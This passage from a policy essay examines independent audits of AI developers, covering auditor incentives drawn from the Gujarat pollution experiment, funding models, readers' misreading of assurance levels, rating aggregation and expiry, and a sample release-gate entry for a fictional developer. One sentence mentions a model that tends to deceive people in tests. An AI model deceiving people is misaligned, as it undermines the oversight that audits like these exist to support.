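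Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits of their emissions. The plants traditionally hired their own auditors, whom the state's pollution regulator had accredited. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

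They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group carried on as before. The other 233 had audits under new rules:

- Each plant got a randomly assigned auditor and could not choose another.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and it was higher than the usual market price.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
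- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in chimney smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the legal limit, where an invented reading would let a client pass and still look plausible.

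Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked in both groups and were more truthful in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come just from having better auditors.

The plants also responded by cutting their actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. These cuts matter more than the auditors' honesty, because an audit is meant to change what the audited company does.

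The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so anyone who wants to copy it can't tell from the results how much each part contributed. Random assignment might have produced most of the effect, or the repeated measurements might have.

It also casts doubt on two popular safeguards. The auditors in the control group had official accreditation, but it didn't keep them honest. Illinois forbids developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the result, but a developer can still penalize an unfavorable audit by hiring someone else the next year. The Act neither assigns auditors nor limits how long one can stay.

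### Few developers and few assessors

Random assignment is the part of the Gujarat reform that would be hardest to apply to AI. Only six companies signed the accord. If five organisations were competent to audit one of them, and two had helped to design its controls, only three would be left in the draw. Each assessor would also expect to meet every developer again within a few years. An assessor who annoys one developer may lose a sixth of the market, whereas a pollution auditor who annoys one plant has hundreds of other possible clients.

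Assigning assessors at random would also waste what they have learned about a company. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it drew on what it had learned in an earlier review. An assessor new to the company would have had to start without that knowledge. This would be less of a problem for a simple check of release logs.

Having a second assessor repeat some of the first assessor's work is more promising, because it needs only one other competent organisation. Suppose the first assessor falsely records 10 of the fictional developer's unsigned updates as signed, and the second rechecks a random fifth of all 400 updates. The chance that the recheck includes none of the 10 is about 0.8^10, or 11%, so an assessor who knew about the recheck would be taking a large risk by falsifying records for a client.

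Paying two assessors for agreeing works for facts they should see the same way, such as a timestamp or a model's score on a stored set of questions. But two experts judging whether the risk of catastrophe is "very low" can disagree honestly. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would have a reason to guess what the other would write.

The final difference is who receives the report. In Gujarat the audits went to a regulator with the power to punish plants, which is presumably why honest audits led plants to pollute less. Under the accord, the findings go to a committee of the company's own board. More honest assessors might therefore change AI developers' behaviour less than they changed that of factories, unless the findings also reach a government or the public.

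### Who should pay AI assessors

Brundage and colleagues want the field to urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body like the PCAOB to audit the auditors. The group includes staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, all of which assess AI systems, so some members are proposing rules for their own trade.

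Cooling-off periods would have a real effect in such a small field. One *Trust but Verify* author has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the paper's advisory group has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected their work. A ban on such moves would make assessors' jobs less attractive to the few people who can do them, and assessors are already scarce.

The simplest way for an evaluator to avoid depending on a client's money is to refuse it. METR has declined payment from AI companies for evaluating their models and relies on donations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. An evaluator with no fee to lose can still fear losing access, and METR has acknowledged leaving some unflattering remarks out of its Frontier Risk Report partly to protect its working relationships. Donations are also unlikely to pay for yearly audits of every large developer.

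Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund to which each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By their estimate, each contribution would be $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, who would have to stop assessing a company after a set period. They point to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

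The amounts look adequate. Even $10 million a year would cover an AAL-3 audit, which Brundage and colleagues expect to cost several million. The plan also includes central payment and outside selection, the two parts of the Gujarat reform that break the link between client and auditor. It could easily add rechecks.

The fund Koivula and Tlaie propose has a weakness in that companies would join voluntarily. A developer that disliked its assessor could stop contributing, and the fund's managers would know this. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money. A compulsory levy would be more reliable, and New York already has something like one. MultiState reports that large developers there must help pay for the office that enforces the RAISE Act. The money funds a regulator rather than auditors, but it shows that a state can charge developers for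 oversight without letting them choose who does it.

The federal government could also provide the assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the government's classified standards for testing models' cyber capabilities. These centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. They already have secure facilities and technical staff. But the proposal concerns tests of models, and the centres would need different skills to check whether an officer signs release forms. They would also depend on the government, which has an interest in seeing American developers succeed.

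Commercial audit firms argue that the existing profession can conduct the assessments if the rules are clear. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may conduct assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of assessors' quality. Her article discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so she would profit from a rule that favoured accredited firms.

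Desai's criticism of the accord is still right. The accord allows a firm to audit a developer's release gate that it helped to design, and a favourable report on a narrow scope could be mistaken for an endorsement of the whole company. Desai also recognises that accountants and technical evaluators each lack some of the skills the work needs. She mentions that the accountants' institute AICPA and the AI insurance company AIUC jointly offer a SOC 2 examination combined with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

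Accreditation mostly shows that an assessor can find problems. In Gujarat, plants paid their auditors, which led able and accredited auditors to report that the plants were clean. Schellman's clients choose and pay it, so the same incentive remains. Accreditation would be more convincing if the accrediting body also repeated a random part of each audit and published how often the results differed.

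The companies that signed the accord could try some of this without waiting for a law. They already have to hire auditors by December 31, and they could pay them through a common account, fix the fees in advance and have a second assessor recheck a sample. The cost would be trivial for six companies that each spend billions of dollars on computing, but they would lose the ability to replace an auditor who reports too many problems.

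## What outside readers take from a rating

Readers can misunderstand a rating even when the assessor is honest and independent. A hospital choosing an AI model will probably see only one sentence or grade from an assessment that took months, and may take it to mean more than the assessor intended.

### "Nothing came to our attention"

A clean limited-assurance report on the fictional developer's release gate might read: "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that any update went live unsigned." A clean reasonable-assurance report might read: "In our opinion, the officer signed every update before it went live."

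Accountants treat "in our opinion" as much stronger wording than "nothing came to our attention". In everyday English, though, "in our opinion" sounds like a hedge, while "nothing came to our attention" sounds as if someone searched and found no problems.

For *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments*, Janvrin, Dilla and colleagues (2017) showed nonprofessional investors a company's financial and sustainability results along with an assurance report. Participants thought that limited assurance conveyed more assurance than reasonable assurance, which is actually the higher level. When the sustainability assurance came in a separate report, they also judged the company a better investment if the assurance was limited.

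Other experiments are somewhat more encouraging. *An investigation of alternative report formats for communicating moderate levels of assurance* (Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett, 2003) tested four formats on 792 shareholders: negative wording, a positive statement, a positive statement with a paragraph on its limitations, and an opinion on the assessor's procedures. The shareholders generally thought these gave less assurance than a traditional high-assurance report. The only significant difference among the four was that the opinion on procedures conveyed more assurance than the positive statement with limitations. Negative wording, which accountants use to signal caution, therefore seems to have had little effect by itself.

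Readers distinguish assurance levels better when reports explicitly compare them. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, varied whether limited and reasonable assurance reports included statements contrasting the evidence and assurance at each level. Without these statements, readers couldn't tell the two levels apart. When only the limited assurance reports included them, as the rules then required, only readers who already knew about assurance could tell the difference. When both kinds of report included them, less informed readers could also tell the difference.

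Distinct names may also help readers tell levels of assurance apart. In *Does level of CPA firm assurance affect investing decisions?* (2019), investors saw less risk with each step up from no accountant involvement to a compilation (in which the accountant only assembles the figures), to a review, and to an audit.

### Noticing the level is not enough

Even readers who know the level of assurance may not adjust their confidence enough. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) asked 117 MBA students and 110 experienced auditors how much they trusted a fictional company's report on its water use. The students stood in for ordinary investors. The limited-assurance version explained that the work was much narrower and that the auditor expressed no opinion. The table shows average confidence on a scale from 1 to 11.

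| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | 6.49 | 7.38 | 0.89 |
| Auditors | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 |

The students were more confident in reasonable assurance than in limited assurance, but the difference was only about half as large as it was for the auditors. The two groups had nearly the same confidence in reasonable assurance, while the students were significantly more confident than the auditors in limited assurance. The evidence that the gap between the groups depends on the assurance level is borderline, because it is significant only in a one-sided test. The auditors' answers are also only a benchmark, because the company was invented and nobody can know how much confidence it deserved.

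The experiment was easier than real life because participants had to identify the level correctly before they could continue, and those who got it wrong received feedback and tried again. *Investors’ Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026) tested business students in Egypt and instead excluded everyone who misidentified the level. This removed 39 of the 87 participants, even though the study had explained the levels at the start. The remaining 48 reacted more favourably to reasonable assurance, but each of them saw both levels, always with limited assurance first, so the contrast was easy to notice.

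A buyer who mistakes a clean limited-assurance report for a reasonable-assurance one can greatly underestimate the chance that a claim is false. In the earlier example with invented miss rates, the buyer would put that chance at about 1% instead of 9%.

Readers may also consider who signed the report. Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009), in *Assurance of sustainability reports*, found that the level of assurance had no significant effect on its own. Reasonable assurance inspired more confidence when it came from a top accountancy firm than from a specialist consultant, but for limited assurance the type of assessor made no difference. The Egyptian students, in contrast, reacted more favourably to reasonable assurance from a non-audit firm than to limited assurance from an audit firm. This matters to AI developers, who may have to choose between a famous accounting firm and a small nonprofit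 with more of the relevant skills.

Under international standards, readers are supposed to judge how much a limited assurance report is worth from its description of the assessor's work. According to *Can Customized Procedure Descriptions Communicate Information Credibility?* (2018), no cited research supports the assumption that typical readers can do this, and the IAASB maintains that even expert practitioners can't put a number on limited assurance. The release gate is an easier case because an assessor can count updates. A reader can judge the extent of the work from "we checked 59 of 400 updates", but not from "we made inquiries and performed other procedures".

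None of these experiments used a rating of an AI developer. Hospital buyers might read more carefully than students with no money at stake, but they would also be reading about a less familiar subject.

### What a single grade loses

Readers who see only a single grade miss any warnings in the report's wording. Auditors sometimes add a paragraph to a clean report to emphasise a particular circumstance. The University of Texas at Austin's *Investors May Be Missing Hidden Warnings in Audit Reports* (2015) describes an analysis of more than 30,000 clean reports on public companies' accounts from 2000 to 2009. Companies were significantly more likely to have to correct their accounts later if the report contained such wording.

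A grade may also fail to distinguish between companies. For the 2024 reporting year, 63 of the 75 companies in the three main Dutch stock indices had outside assurance on their sustainability information. Kamp-Roelands's study *The CSRD* found that none of the conclusions was qualified, but almost all the reports had a paragraph emphasising some matter. A pass mark would have been the same for all 63 companies, and a warning flag would have appeared on nearly all of them. To tell the companies apart, a reader would have to know what each paragraph was about.

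### Two developers with the same average

A rating that covers several controls loses more information when the rater combines the scores. Suppose a rater scores two developers on four controls, each out of 10.

| Control | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Release gate | 6, evidenced | 8, asserted |
| Protection of model weights | 6, evidenced | 8, asserted |
| Misuse classifiers | 6, evidenced | 8, evidenced |
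| Incident response | 6, evidenced | 8, evidenced |

The rater gives only half credit for asserted practices, so B's scores become 4, 4, 8 and 8. Both developers now average 6. Other rules give different results:

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average, ignoring the evidence | 6 | 8 |
| Average, with half credit for assertions | 6 | 6 |
| Weakest control, with half credit for assertions | 6 | 4 |
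| Quality and evidence reported separately | 6 on all four controls, all evidenced | 8 on two controls, evidenced; 8 claimed on the other two |

The rater can put B ahead of A, level with it or behind it by changing only the rule. A's 6 is based on what an assessor found, whereas B's 6 is the midpoint between two possibilities. B's true average is 8 if its asserted controls are as good as it claims, and 4 if they don't exist. MORSECORP's fall from 104 to −142 shows that the worse possibility is plausible.

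An average is easy to compare across many companies, and one badly judged control has little effect on it. But readers care about different controls. A hospital worried about dangerous answers might well prefer B, whose classifiers are better and backed by evidence. A government worried about theft of the weights should prefer A, or ask B for its records.

The weakest-control rule makes sense when an attacker can choose where to strike, because excellent locks on one door don't help if another is open. The rule is also harsh, because a developer with scores of 4, 10, 10 and 10 gets the same result as one with four 4s, and has no reason to improve anything except its weakest control.

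Neither averaging the figures for each control nor taking the worst one accounts for how controls work together. Suppose a developer keeps copies of its weights at two sites, and a thief has a 10% chance of breaking into each. If the chances are independent, the thief has a 19% chance of getting the weights. If a harmful request instead has to pass two classifiers that each miss 10% of such requests, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get through. Both rules give 10% in both cases.

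Reporting the scores separately avoids these problems, but readers must then weigh the scores themselves. Some readers, and probably some journalists, will just average them. A rater can make that harder by describing the evidence in words instead of scoring it.

### Findings that readers stretch

A reader can understand a finding and still apply it too broadly. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion drawn by treating one part of a company as representative of the whole. They describe four forms, shown here with examples.

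| Form | What the assessor correctly found | What a reader wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|
| **Portfolio blindness** | The main chatbot has strong safeguards | So do internal research models and versions for particular customers |
| **Configuration drift** | The system refused harmful requests during the test | It still does, although the developer has since relaxed a filter or connected a new tool |
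| **Non-compositional safety** | The model behaves safely in single conversations | It is also safe as an agent that uses many tools in a long task |
| **Boundary mismatch** | The public service has good login checks and monitoring | The weights and training systems behind it are just as secure |

Readers can also overestimate risk from an alarming result about a model. A model that tends to deceive people in tests may pose little risk if the system around it has strong controls.

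Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should focus on the company as a whole and list the assumptions under which findings about one part apply to the rest. This is convincing for high-stakes decisions. But whole-company audits are expensive, and a narrow finding does no harm as long as its scope is stated. For example, "the chatbot team followed the gate" is useful, but it becomes misleading if the developer's press release drops the scope and says "independent assessors confirmed our release gate".

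News coverage can change what a rating appears to measure. The AI Safety Index grades companies, largely on what they disclose, and its publisher says it can't verify their claims. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Not Safe?* calls a 2025 edition of the index a "safety audit", and its subheading says the audit found that leading AI tools "fail global safety benchmarks". A reader would naturally, but wrongly, assume that somebody had inspected the companies or put every tool through the same test.

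The article also reports that companies achieved 8% to 35% "compliance" with criteria from safety-critical industries. This description closely matches the work of Stelling and colleagues, who scored written frameworks rather than conduct.

The article does mention that a panel of experts evaluated the companies' safety practices. A single article also can't show how common the mistake is. This misreading made the companies look worse, but if one of them had earned an A, the word "audit" would have made it look better, because "passes safety audit" implies much more than "publishes good documents".

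### When a rating goes out of date

A rating looks the same a year after publication, even if the system it describes has changed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to check each part of a company about as often as it changes. They suggest examining governance and release gates once or twice a year, and training runs and releases as they happen. Software would monitor settings and model behaviour continuously.

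They also want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the changes that require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would carry a warning or a lower level until the review was complete. A simpler alternative is a fixed expiry date. Other industries have similar rules. In aviation, for instance, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

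AI developers change their products far more often, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on which changes should count. At 400 updates a year, a rating that lapsed with every update would last less than a day on average. If only major new models counted, a developer could relax a filter and keep its rating.

It makes more sense to set separate conditions for when the finding on each control expires. A finding about signatures can stay valid through hundreds of updates, but not through a change to a new release system. A finding about classifiers may no longer hold after the next change to the model or its filters. If a rater combines the two in one grade, either the whole grade expires with the classifier finding or part of it is out of date.

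Readers also need a way to find out when a rating has lapsed, because an expired report in a hospital's purchasing file looks the same as a valid one. Brundage and colleagues imagine a public tracker, run by an oversight body, that shows each company's lead auditor and latest audit conclusions.

### A sample entry for the release gate

The entry below covers the fictional developer's gate for one year. It includes most of what Brundage and colleagues want in an audit report, such as the scope, the exclusions and the reasons for them.

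| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Control** | Release gate: a named officer signs off completed safety tests before any model update goes live |
| **Finding** | The gate worked, except possibly for 12 updates in March. The officer signed the other 388 updates before they went live, and held back three more. |
| **Evidence seen** | The release log, which the assessor exported and compared with server records; sign-off and go-live times for 388 updates; test results for 40 of these, chosen at random, on which the assessor reached the same decision as the officer |
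| **Evidence missing, and why** | Sign-offs for 12 updates, because a server failure destroyed them; all changes to filters, because staff make them in a system that keeps no history |
| **Level of assurance** | Reasonable for the signatures, since the assessor checked every surviving record; limited for the quality of the officer's reviews, since the assessor repeated only 40; none for changes to filters |
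| **Period covered** | January 1 to December 31, 2025 |
| **Conditions that void it** | A new release system; a change in who may sign or in what counts as an update; evidence that staff could alter the log. Otherwise the entry expires on December 31, 2026. |

Accountants also combine levels of assurance in a single report. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) include a sample that gives both reasonable and limited assurance on the same company's sustainability report.

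The entry separates the signatures from the reviews because the evidence for them differs. Even though the assessor and the officer matched on all 40 sampled decisions, the formula for clean samples shows that they could still disagree on up to about 7% of updates. The entry also doesn't cover whether the safety tests target the right dangers, which an assessor would have to examine separately.

### What fits on a short label

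An obvious objection is that hardly anyone will read a rating this long. At roughly 200 words per control, a rating of 20 controls would take about 4,000 words. Longer reports can also backfire. Janvrin and colleagues found that when a single report covered both financial and sustainability assurance, participants found it harder to understand and considered the sustainability information less credible.

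The objection is right about the general public but much weaker for insurers, regulators and hospital purchasing departments, which read longer documents than this before they sign contracts. They need the details, and a general reader can have a short label that comes from the same entry:

*Release gate, 2025: officer signed first in all 388 cases checked. Records lost for 12 more. Filter changes not checked. Expires December 2026.*

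This label is safe because it names only one control. It shouldn't call the developer "safe" or "certified", since the entry doesn't support a conclusion about the whole company. It should also avoid "limited" and "reasonable" on their own, because readers confuse them and "limited" means poor controls on some British scales. If there is room, a contrast of the kind Low and Boo tested would help, such as "based on records, not only on interviews".

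Even the shortest label should keep the words "filter changes not checked". Without them, many readers will assume that the assessor checked everything, and the developer has an incentive to let them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary of its audit together with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. An auditor should refuse to give that statement for a label that doesn't say the filter changes went unchecked.

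Assessors could also test a label before using it by showing it to 50 hospital buyers and asking whether it means anyone has checked the filters. If nearly half answered wrongly, as happened with the levels in Egypt, the label would need rewording.
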